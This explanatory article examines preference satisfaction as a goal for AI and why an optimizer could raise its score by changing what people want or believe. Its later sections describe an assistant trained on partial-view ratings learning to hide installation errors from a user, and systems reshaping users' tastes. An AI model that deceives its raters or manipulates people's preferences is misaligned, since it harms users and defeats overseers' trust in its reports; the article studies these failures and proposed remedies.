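# Preference satisfaction as an objective and the incentive to change what people want

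## Preferences, their satisfaction, and why it is proposed as a goal

Preference satisfaction is a standard for judging how well things go for people by whether they get what they want. A preference is satisfied when the world is actually the way the person wants it to be. Economists have long used the standard to compare policies, and a school of moral philosophers holds that nothing else is good in itself. It has also attracted people who think about what goal to give a powerful AI system, since it seems to spare them from deciding what is good for everybody else. A difficulty for all these uses is that someone can increase preference satisfaction by changing what people want to fit the world, as well as by changing the world to fit what they want.

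### Preferences and desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". "Subjective" here means only that the evaluation belongs to someone, so "Ann prefers apples to bananas" is a different claim from "apples are better than bananas". A desire, by contrast, has a single object. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on desire, if Nora desires tea, she will tend to make herself a cup, feel an urge for it while she has none, and find her thoughts going back to it. Most writers on welfare use the two words interchangeably, and the difference matters little to the arguments about preference satisfaction.

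Economists usually treat preferences as being over bundles of goods, but whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to heat a house, build one or make a sculpture. Philosophers therefore tend to say that people have preferences over states of the world.

Desires also differ in strength, which is hard to define precisely. Burdman (2025) argues that it has several dimensions. Economists use gambles to assign it a number. In his essay on morality and rational behavior in the collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines a man who pays $5 for one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so in money terms the ticket is a bad buy. If the man is choosing consistently, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car.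 Enough choices of this kind yield a utility function, a scale on which each outcome has a number. Like a temperature scale, it has an arbitrary zero and unit, so we cannot tell from it alone whether one person wants something more than another does.

People have preferences about their own preferences. In a 1971 passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College, Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires and thought the capacity to form them distinctively human. An addict who craves a drug and wishes the craving would go away has a second-order preference against a first-order one. A second-order preference can also support a first-order one, as with the teenager in Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* who wants to become a pop star and also wants nobody to talk her out of it.

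Zinke defines a person's preference that p as satisfied if and only if p. The person need not know that p. A mother who wants her son abroad to be safe gets what she wants if he is safe, even if she has not heard from him. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise says that the standard philosophical theory requires no feeling of fulfillment. Preference satisfaction therefore differs from felt satisfaction, which is the belief or feeling that a desire has been met.

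### What choices and words show

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices. On the simplest version, a person who picks X when Y was also on offer reveals that she considers X at least as good as Y. Economists call preferences defined this way revealed preferences. Stated preferences are those people report, for example in surveys or star ratings. On the more common view, a preference is an attitude, a state of mind that helps cause both what a person does and what she says.

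What people choose, what they say they want, and what they actually want can differ. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes Ron, a patient with severe pneumonia. Medicine A would cure him and medicine B would do nothing, but Ron believes the reverse and asks for B. His choice reveals a preference for B, although he wants to get well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there is an orange beside it. Taken at face value, her choices show that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. People also misreport their wants because they are confused or want to fit in, as Tomasik (2013) points out in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*. Some preferences never show up in choices, such as the hope that one's own lottery number will come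 up.

So inferring a person's attitude from her behavior requires assumptions about what she believed and how she understood the situation. Economists can often accept this limitation, since many of their models need only predict what people will buy. Someone who wants to satisfy Ron's preferences can't, because giving him B would match his choice but leave him ill.

### From well-being to preference utilitarianism

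The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being says that getting what she wants is good in itself for a person, and that wanting something that does not come about is bad for her. The stronger the desire, the greater the benefit or harm. By Heathwood's account, it is one of the leading theories of the last hundred years, and it became so through welfare economics. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and they used desires, measured in money, to gauge those states indirectly. Later welfare economists stopped referring to states of consciousness but continued to measure welfare by desires.

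One argument for the desire theory is that it is hard to believe you can benefit a woman by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The philosopher Peter Railton held, as a principle, that what is good for a person must connect with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. The theory can also explain why knowledge and friendship look like goods for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them. It does imply that friendship doesn't benefit the rare person who has no interest in friends. Heathwood finds this at least as plausible as saying that friendship benefits him anyway, though many readers will disagree.

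Hardly anyone defends the theory without restrictions. One common restriction is to count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a skier who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a trip coming up. The snow falls but the trip is cancelled, and it seems wrong to say that the snow did her any good. Another restriction is to count what people would want if they were better informed, as Railton's "rational and aware" already suggests.

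Preference utilitarianism adds a moral claim, that the right action is the one that produces the most preference satisfaction over everybody affected. In its simplest form the quantity to maximize is

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

where i runs over people and j over each person's preferences, wᵢⱼ is the strength of a preference on some scale common to all, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the preference is satisfied and 0 if it is not. One could just as well score a frustrated preference as −1. While the set of preferences and their strengths stay fixed, the change makes no difference to which action comes out best, because it doubles every total and then subtracts the same constant from each. Once an action can add, remove or strengthen preferences, the two scorings can disagree.

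Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up people's satisfactions. In the first, someone chooses between two social systems without knowing which of the n places in society she will occupy, with a 1/n chance of each. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which here is (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n, the average utility of everyone in the society. The second argument assumes that each person's preferences, and those of a moral judge, are consistent in the way decision theory requires, and that the judge prefers A to B whenever somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B. Harsanyi proved that the judge must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with every weight positive. If the judge treats people alike, the weights are equal.

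The mathematics is sound, but it does not settle how to put different people's utilities on one scale. Harsanyi relied on empathy to do this, by which he meant imagining oneself with another person's tastes and upbringing. He also assumed that people would react in much the same way if they did not differ in such respects, and admitted that no observation could test this assumption directly. Both arguments also take the n utility functions as given.

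R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher with an essay in the same collection, reached nearly the same view from the logic of moral words. He argued that to say someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation just like this one, whichever role one has in it. The person judging must therefore imagine being each person affected, with that person's desires instead of her own, and she will then want those desires to be satisfied. Her own ideals still count, but only as the desires of one party among the rest. Hare favored maximizing total satisfaction and Harsanyi the average, which lead to the same choices unless a decision affects how many people there are. Hare counted the desires a prudent and informed person would have, rather than people's actual wants, and Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice.

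Peter Singer, whom Hare taught at Oxford, brought the view to a much larger public. He told an interviewer for The Sun that consequences are good or bad according to whether they fulfill or thwart the preferences of any beings affected. In the preface to the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, his best-known textbook, Singer (2011) later wrote that he could no longer maintain with any confidence that a position "based solely on preference utilitarianism" gave a satisfactory answer to questions about whether bringing a new being into existence can make up for the death of another. In these cases, an action determines which preferences will exist.

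### Why it appeals as a goal for machines

A person can apply a vague moral theory with tact, but a machine will apply its goal exactly, and most moral theories look bad when applied that way. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering makes this the main argument for preference utilitarianism. Critics of any proposed machine goal tend to say that, strictly applied, it leads to some outcome that nobody wants, such as dictatorship, killing people for their organs, or so much happiness that life becomes dull. According to the essay, a machine that satisfies preferences will not bring about an outcome if nobody wants it. Its designers need only define what it is for a creature to want something, rather than draw up a list of human values, which would be long and probably wrong.

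This is a good answer to the cases on the critics' list, provided that people's wants don't change while the machine acts. It also leaves much to be decided, as the author partly concedes, because someone must say what has preferences and how strong they are. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room at that temperature, and is willing to give it an extremely tiny weight. Others would give it none. Preferences can't settle that question, because we have to know whose preferences count before consulting them.

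A second attraction is that preference satisfaction defers to people about what is good for them. Harsanyi called this preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. Tomasik gives the example of a monk who fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling. A machine that maximized happiness would have some reason to bring him food, while one that maximized satisfied preferences would normally leave him alone. Tomasik likens the principle to the Golden Rule because he wants his own preferences to be satisfied and does not always want to be made happier.

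Preferences are also easier to observe than happiness. People know their own happiness by introspection, whereas anybody can watch what they choose. Harsanyi gives this as one of the two main reasons why economists moved from happiness to preferences. (The other was that they no longer believed that people do everything for pleasure.) This is a large advantage for a machine that learns from data, since records of what people click, buy and say are plentiful. Harsanyi warns, though, that actual choices do not always indicate real preferences, and the data would include choices like Ron's request for the wrong medicine.

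### Optimizers and training on human ratings

An optimizer is any agent or system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given objective. For example, a route planner that minimizes travel time returns the fastest route on its map, even if that route runs through a private yard that somebody entered as a street. The search finds actions that raise the score whether or not the person who wrote the objective had them in mind, and a system with more available actions has more unintended ways to raise it. If the objective is to satisfy preferences and some of the available actions influence people, then changing their preferences is one way to raise the score.

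Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the closest method in wide use to training an AI system on the formula for W, which no company does. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. After many such comparisons, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73 percent. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to models that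 follow instructions, with about 40 contractors as raters. The reward model predicts a stated preference, often that of a hired rater who has read the answer once, and predicting that preference is far from knowing whether the user got what she wanted.

Developers now train models on other signals besides human ratings. For mathematics and programming, they can have a computer check the answer or run the code, and reward the model when it passes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way in January 2025, but still used reward models based on preferences in a last stage, for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers also have AI models grade answers against written principles, as Anthropic began to do in 2022, and some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Companies publish little about the proportions,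 so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's behavior comes from ratings. But no program can check whether advice was good or a tone was right, so the target for those qualities still comes largely from what people say they like, or from models that have learned to predict it.

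## Why an optimizer would change what people want

An optimizer told to satisfy preferences will change people's preferences if doing so raises its score more than any other use of the same resources. Four premises imply that this would often be the case.

1. The objective scores an outcome by the preferences people have in that outcome, whatever they wanted before.
2. Preferences change, and outsiders can cause the changes.
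3. Some preferences cost less to satisfy than the ones people have now.
4. The optimizer can move people to the cheaper preferences, for less than the move saves.

Reshaping means raising the score by changing preferences instead of meeting the existing ones.

The designer of an objective can easily adopt the first premise without noticing. A recommender system that learns from clicks counts each click when the user makes it, and by then its earlier suggestions may have changed what he likes to click on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this as scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about welfare economics, that people's choices become an unreliable measure of welfare when the system observing them also helps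 to form the preferences behind them.

There is plenty of evidence for the second premise, but much of it concerns small changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews several decades of it. People like a medical treatment better when they hear the odds of surviving it than when they hear the odds of dying. Hunger affects how patient they are. After choosing between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more, mainly if they had no firm preference to begin with. None of these effects comes close to giving a person a new set of desires, but the argument doesn't require that. An optimizer could also use small changes, though it would gain less from them.

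The third premise is hard to dispute, since a man who wants a walk by the river is easier to satisfy than one who wants a house there. Whether the fourth holds depends on what the system can do. A video site can suggest the next video, while the superintelligent machines that philosophers imagine could operate on people's brains.

In symbols, let S(x, P) be the score when the world is in state x and people have preferences P, and let P₀ be the preferences they would have if the optimizer left them alone. An optimizer with no influence over people looks for the x that makes S(x, P₀) as large as possible. One that does have influence searches over every pair (x, P) that it can bring about. Leaving people alone is still among its options, so

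max S(x, P) ≥ max S(x, P₀)

where the left side ranges over worlds and preferences together and the right side over worlds only. If the left side is strictly larger, every plan that reaches it changes somebody's preferences. The objective then has an influence incentive, meaning that every policy that maximizes it changes people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. Nobody has to program the machine to manipulate people for this to happen.

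### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrated the danger with an unstoppably powerful genie. It says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders so exactly that it polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it can reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and because it takes its instructions literally, without the common sense that people rely on when they give each other orders.

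Muehlhauser and Helm then ask what a machine like this would do with various moral theories. If it maximized pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny minds, each replaying one blissful experience. If it minimized suffering, it might painlessly kill everybody. If it maximized the satisfaction of desires, it could probably score higher by rewiring people to be fully satisfied "while lying quietly on the ground" than by building and maintaining a utopia for people as they are. Muehlhauser and Helm mean actual satisfaction, not just the feeling of it, since the rewired people would want to lie on the ground and would be doing so. They also quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned in 2010 of an advanced AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

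The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation: a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A summary of his view on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, gives the example of a machine told to make people smile, which might paralyze their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers rule out interfering with the muscles, it can instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Programmers tend to miss such methods because they are thinking of ordinary ones, such as telling jokes. Even a machine clever enough to work out what the programmers meant would still pursue the goal they wrote down.

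Critics such as Richard Loosemore reply that this argument assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build. Today's language models partly support that reply, since a chatbot asked to make someone smile will tell a joke. But engineers still train these models against numerical scores, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) warns that sufficiently capable agents often exploit loopholes in an objective, even one learned from data. It also gives conditions under which almost any objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough.

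The people on the ground are in one respect a harder case than the paralyzed smile. The programmers can say that the machine missed the point, because a smile is only a sign of what they wanted. Someone who believes that only satisfied preferences are good in themselves can't say this about a world where everybody has what they want. Zinke gives the example of Ben, who is starving. We could give him food or make him want to die, and preference utilitarianism compares the two only by how much satisfaction results. Zinke quotes John Rawls, who reached the same conclusion in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Rawls wrote that if satisfaction is all that matters, we must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" that promise more of it.

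Zinke describes an extreme case of this, a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference of the people plugged into it and leaves them wanting the world exactly as it is. The theory implies that everyone ought to plug in and to plug in everyone else. Zinke expects many readers to find this counterintuitive, even if the machine is only allowed to change the content of existing preferences.

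### An example with numbers

In a simple example, an optimizer has 500 units of resources to satisfy the desires of 100 people. Each person has 10 equally strong desires, and each satisfied desire adds 1 to the score. Satisfying a desire takes 5 units, so if the optimizer leaves people alone, it can satisfy 100 of their 1,000 desires, or one each. But if it can also use 4 units to replace a person's ten desires with ten that take only 0.1 units each to satisfy, it can do better. Altering everyone takes 400 units, and the remaining 100 are enough to satisfy all 1,000 new desires. The score is ten times as high, though nobody has received anything they originally wanted.

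With these invented figures, the optimizer can alter a person and satisfy all ten of her desires using the 5 units it would need to satisfy one desire of someone it leaves alone. The alteration takes 4 units and the ten desires together take 1.

### The wish not to be altered

People would object to being altered, and the optimizer has to count that objection as a preference. Suppose each person's wish not to be altered has weight w, where an ordinary desire has weight 1, and that it adds to the score only when the optimizer respects it. Leaving everyone alone now scores 100 + 100w, and altering everyone still scores 1,000, so altering everyone scores higher whenever w is below 9. Altering only some of the people can't beat both plans, because each person altered changes the total by the same amount, 9 − w.

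So the objection can protect people only if the wish is strong enough. With w at 8, the optimizer alters all 100 people, even though each of them would do better, judged by their present desires, if it left them alone. This undercuts the Reducing Suffering essay's assurance that the machine will not bring about what nobody wants.

A wish of weight 9 matters to a person nine times as much as any one of her other desires, and almost as much as all ten together. Many people would object that strongly to brain surgery that changed their desires. Zinke mentions a very strong preference that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. Few people feel as strongly about a playlist that slowly shifts their taste in music, which is much closer to the influence that today's systems have. Secrecy would not help the optimizer, because a wish not to be altered goes unsatisfied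 whether or not the person finds out.

A more serious difficulty is that the optimizer can also alter the wish not to be altered. Zinke considers the objection that people have second-order preferences against interference with their first-order ones, and replies that we should then change the second-order preferences first. If third-order preferences prevent this, Zinke would start with those, and if the hierarchy never ends, change all the relevant preferences at once. In the example, suppose that the same 4 units also turn the wish not to be altered into an equally strong wish to have been altered. Altering everyone now scores 1,000 + 100w, while leaving them alone scores 100 + 100w, so altering them scores higher however large w is.

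If the optimizer only deletes the wish, the result depends on how the objective counts frustrated preferences. If they count for nothing, the threshold stays at 9. If each counts as a loss equal to its strength, leaving people alone scores 100 − 900 + 100w, because 900 of their preferences are frustrated, and altering them scores 1,000. Altering them then scores higher whenever w is below 18.

Zinke allows for one kind of wish that resists this treatment, the wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. It has no place in the hierarchy, and any change to it violates it. But satisfying all the person's other preferences may outweigh that one violation.

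Someone who wants her preferences left alone will hardly be reassured to hear that we would change her highest-order preferences first. She thinks her present wish should still count after we have removed it. That is a good reply, but it rejects the first premise, that only the preferences people end up with matter. The fact that she has the wish now doesn't show that it should still count once it is gone.

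### What altering people would cost

The example also assumes that altering people is cheap. Let it cost c units a person instead of 4. Altering one person and satisfying her ten new desires then takes c + 1 units, which could otherwise satisfy (c + 1)/5 ordinary desires. Altering her gains 10 and loses w, so it pays when

10 − w > (c + 1)/5, or equivalently c < 49 − 5w.

If nobody minds being altered, it is worth using almost 49 units to alter a person when satisfying everything she originally wanted would take 50. If people do mind, each extra point of w lowers that limit by 5. A strong objection and an alteration that needs many units can therefore together prevent reshaping when neither would alone.

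A bigger budget can also remove the incentive. With 5,000 units, the optimizer can satisfy all 1,000 desires as they are, so it would gain nothing by altering people. The same may be true in more extreme scenarios, because a machine powerful enough to rewire everybody's brain would presumably also make houses and medicine cheap.

Muehlhauser and Helm give two further reasons to expect rewiring, and both apply even when resources are plentiful. First, a single person's preferences can be incoherent. A patient may want an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuse it when told that 10 in 100 die. No amount of resources will satisfy both preferences, but changing one of them removes the conflict. Second, different people's preferences conflict, as when two runners both want to win the same race. An optimizer could satisfy everyone by making them want only things that don't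 interfere with what others want, such as lying on the ground.

A critic might reasonably doubt that clashes between desires would lead an optimizer to rewire people wholesale. Removing a clash usually takes one change on one side. The slower runner could come to want a good race instead of a win, and the patient could settle on one view of the operation. Sometimes such a change seems right. Zinke describes a couple, Ann and Ben, who can afford one honeymoon and want to take it together, though she prefers the mountains and he prefers the sea. If we want both of them satisfied, we should try to persuade one of them to prefer the other's choice. For an optimizer to choose wholesale rewiring, it would also have to be easier than making many small corrections. That may be true for a machine capable of very advanced neurosurgery, but Muehlhauser and Helm give no figures for it.

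Effort is much less of an obstacle when the influence is mild. A video site has to suggest something anyway, so picking suggestions that also shift people's tastes takes little extra work. Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral. Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's coauthors, has argued that content-selection algorithms already make their users' preferences easier to satisfy.

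### Counting only present preferences

The remaining option is to drop the first premise and score every outcome by the preferences people have now. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that AI learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it to reinforce its behavior. He later accepted that such a system might alter people so that they expressed more happiness, and he turned to scoring outcomes by people's current preferences instead.

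In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes a way to remove the incentive to change what people want. The machine first learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. In the simplest version of the objective, it predicts how each person, at some future time, will rate her life then from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. But people are part of the machine's environment, so it can raise the ratings by changing the people who give them. Hibbard therefore uses a model of each person as she is today to explore and rate a simulation of the future, so that changing what she will want later doesn't change her rating.

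In the example with 100 people, the score would count only the 1,000 desires they started with. Altering someone uses 4 units and satisfies none of these desires, so the optimizer leaves everybody alone even if w is zero. Only this one of the three objections defeats the argument outright, because it doesn't depend on how strongly people object or how many units altering them takes.

Scoring outcomes by people's present desires still leaves some reasons to change people. Suppose that fifty villagers want a bridge and one landowner is going to block it in court. Changing his mind would not satisfy his present desire to keep the land as it is, but it would get the villagers their bridge, and their fifty present desires may outweigh his. So although the score no longer rewards making people easier to satisfy, it can still reward changing the minds of people who would block what others want.

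Scoring an optimizer by people's current preferences can also keep those preferences from changing, as Carroll and colleagues show. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility of an AI that governs by the values of the 2020s while humanity matures over tens of thousands of years.

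The restriction also needs a justification. Zinke considers a more flexible rule: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only where that is impossible. This would let the parents of a teenager who sings terribly but wants to be a pop star interest her in painting or sports, while keeping everyone else out of the preference adjustment machine. But if satisfaction is the only good, there is no reason to put the preferences people already have ahead of those they could acquire. People do want their present preferences to come first, but that is one more preference to weigh, like the wish not to be altered. Zinke suspects that the real reason is something like autonomy, or people forming their own preferences, and doubts that this fits naturally into preference utilitarianism.

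## Getting what one wants and believing that one has it

An optimizer could also change only what people believe, leaving the world and their desires as they are. Whether this raises its score depends on what the score measures. Take a woman who wants her husband to be faithful. He may be faithful without her believing it, she may believe it when it is false, and the belief may give her no pleasure if, after thirty years, she takes his faithfulness for granted. Some people may get what they want, know it and still not enjoy it, which Tomasik suggests could be true of someone who craves electrical stimulation of the brain.

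*The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) compares four lives that differ only in whether one desire is satisfied and whether the person believes it is. Here are the four lives for the marriage example, with a 1 where the desire adds to the score.

| Her husband is | She believes he is | Actual satisfaction | Felt satisfaction | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
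| faithful | unfaithful | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| unfaithful | faithful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unfaithful | unfaithful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Actual and felt satisfaction give different scores only in the middle rows, where she is mistaken. This is why philosophers who debate the two mostly use examples of people who are mistaken about their own lives.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you want. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank. You choose your experiences two years at a time, and once inside you don't know that you are in the tank. If all that matters is how life feels, you should plug in. Nozick thinks we would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person,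 and the machine provides only the experience of it. In a later discussion he gives a more ordinary example. An artist is proud of his work and happy with his family, but his friends only pretend to admire the work, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, even if they never found out.

A refusal to plug in proves less than it seems to, because we might fear that the machine will break down or just prefer the life we already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, the students disagreed about whether to leave. Hawkins would not enter, because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, whether or not knowing is good for her.

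She therefore prefers a comparison she adapts from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily to 100 in the real world. Her twin sister Polly spends the same 100 years in an experience machine that gives her exactly Molly's experiences. Nobody has to choose anything, so fear and habit don't affect the judgment. If Molly has the better life, something besides experience matters. The desire theory can explain what that is, because Molly actually visits Japan when she wants to, while Polly only seems to go.

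Crisp doubts that we should trust our reaction to such cases. According to *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016), Crisp argues that early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and therefore did better, which could explain why we think contact with reality is good for people even if it isn't. Bramble replies that Crisp should tell us which of our intuitions about well-being we can still trust by this reasoning. We might have to doubt the intuition that pleasure is good for us, since a taste for food and sex also helped our ancestors.

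### The experience requirement

Other cases make felt satisfaction look more important. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives an even more remote example, in which a person wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Even if the number is prime, it is hard to see how that benefits him.

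These cases support an experience requirement, the principle that nothing benefits or harms a person unless it enters her experience. Many people feel, as Bramble puts it, that something with no effect on your experiences does not "touch" you in the way a benefit must. *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021) offers a more theoretical argument. Plausibly, only beings capable of experience can be well or badly off. But if things we never experience can benefit us, it is unclear why they couldn't also benefit a tree. The paper grants that opponents can usually solve this problem, but only by taking unattractive steps. Desire theorists can reply, fairly naturally, that trees don't want anything. Tomasik, who gives a little weight even to thermostats, could not give this reply so easily.

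The case of a deceived wife is the best argument against the requirement that something must affect a person's experience to harm her. The wife wanted her husband to be faithful, and feeling that he was faithful doesn't satisfy that desire. If she learned of his affairs, she would be upset because she thinks they were already bad for her. The requirement implies instead that the affairs do her no harm until she learns of them, and that a friend who tells her the truth is the one who makes her life worse.

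Parfit tries to account for both kinds of case by counting only desires about a person's own life. This includes the wife's desire and excludes the desires about the stranger and the atoms. It also leads to some fine distinctions. Suppose a father in exile can never hear from his children. On this view, his life is no worse if an avalanche kills one of them, but it is worse if they turn out badly because of how he raised them, since he wanted to be a good parent and failed.

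Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, doubts that this restriction identifies the problem. He describes an author under a repressive regime whose strongest desire is for his book to find readers. A friend smuggles it abroad and it becomes a great success, but the author never finds out. The author's desire is about his own life, yet Forrester thinks he benefits no more than Parfit did from the stranger's recovery. He concludes that a person benefits only if her desire is satisfied and she is aware that it is, as in the last column of the table. This view still makes Molly better off than Polly, although their lives feel the same. Forrester admits that intuition alone can't settle the author's case, and some philosophers would count even the stranger's recovery as a benefit. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* defends the simple theory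 on which all of a person's desires count.

### What an optimizer gains by lying

In the earlier example, an optimizer had 500 units to spend on 1,000 desires, each taking 5 units to satisfy. Suppose half a unit is enough to convince someone that one of her desires has been satisfied. If the score counts felt satisfaction, the optimizer can reach the full 1,000 without satisfying any desires. Forrester makes a similar objection to a theory of Heathwood's, on which you benefit just by believing your desire is satisfied. On that theory, deceiving yourself would be the most direct way to become better off whenever a false belief is easier to acquire than what you want.

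If the optimizer is scored on whether desires are actually satisfied, lying does not by itself raise the score, and it frustrates most people's desire not to be deceived. The optimizer might still lie in order to satisfy other desires, for example to get the landowner to drop his case against the villagers' bridge. On Forrester's view, it would have a reason to satisfy people's desires and to let them know, but no reason to keep a promise to someone who will never find out whether it did.

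Actual satisfaction therefore looks like the better goal for a machine, but engineers have to measure it. In practice they do this by asking people, who can rate only what they know about.

### Ratings from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when human raters don't see everything an AI system does in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an assistant has installed the drivers for a user's graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its chips. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. The drivers alone are worth 1 to her, and the drivers and CUDA together are worth 11, but a failed attempt at CUDA brings the total down to −4. She dislikes hidden failures, so suppose one brings the total down to −5.

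If CUDA installs successfully half the time, logging errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average and hiding them is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, so the assistant should log them. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA. If the user thinks the two explanations are equally likely, she rates this log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives a failure she can see. Hiding errors therefore gets an average rating of (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, compared with 3.5 for logging them, so training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide them.

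More suspicion on her part would help. If she gives probability q to a hidden failure, she values the silent log at 1 − 6q, which is above −4 as long as q is below 5/6. The assistant therefore does better by being honest only if she is more than 83 percent sure that it is hiding a failure.

The general result follows from a simple identity. Let J be how good a way of behaving really is on average, and J_obs how good it looks to the rater. Then

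J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Training on ratings maximizes J_obs. If the result looks better than the best behavior but is really worse, then E⁺ must be higher or E⁻ lower. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system gets better ratings by increasing the overestimates. They call it overjustification when a system does something worse and thereby reduces the underestimates. They prove that, if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, training that misses the best behavior in this way must produce at least one of the two. By deception they mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so the assistant doesn't need to intend to mislead anyone.

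A very suspicious user may get overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 1 in 10 chance of installing, and the user is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant ought to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which she would value at −4.4, so the assistant gets a better rating by attempting the CUDA installation openly, which is worth −2.5 on average.

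One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see and how she interprets it. When Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary training went wrong, it produced the best behavior in three. It failed in the case with even odds and an evenly divided user. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings can't show how she values each outcome. With real raters, someone would also have to find out what they believe.

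Later papers propose other remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that the reward model receives a record of everything the assistant did, while the person it learns from saw only part of it. In the simplest case, the paper suggests giving the model only what the person saw. *RLHS* (2025) argues that raters also go wrong because they can't foresee the consequences of advice, and proposes simulating those consequences so that raters can judge in hindsight. That should help with a bad recommendation that would be discovered within a week, but much less with an error that nobody ever discovers. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the analysis to AI agents, whose evaluators may not have time to read everything the agents did.

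The theorem describes a system that has maximized its ratings perfectly after unlimited comparisons. No real system has done that, but when researchers trained chatbots to please simulated users, the chatbots learned to mislead some of those users.

### Changed desires without deception

If the user could see everything and never misjudged it, the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. But Lang and colleagues assume that what she values stays fixed, and an assistant that talks to her every day may be able to change it. If it persuaded her that she had never needed CUDA, and she came to assign a value of 11 to having the drivers alone, it could stop after installing the drivers every time, show her a complete and accurate log, and still get the highest rating.

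People who want to write novels would not get what they want in Nozick's experience machine, because they would not write any. But an optimizer could first make them want only the experience of writing one, and the machine would then actually satisfy their desires. Nozick, unlike a preference utilitarian, can still object, since he thinks contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it.

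Parfit describes a simpler case, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and then gives you as much as you need for the rest of your life. You wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose and satisfy it at once, and nobody has deceived you.

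## Giving a person new desires and then satisfying them

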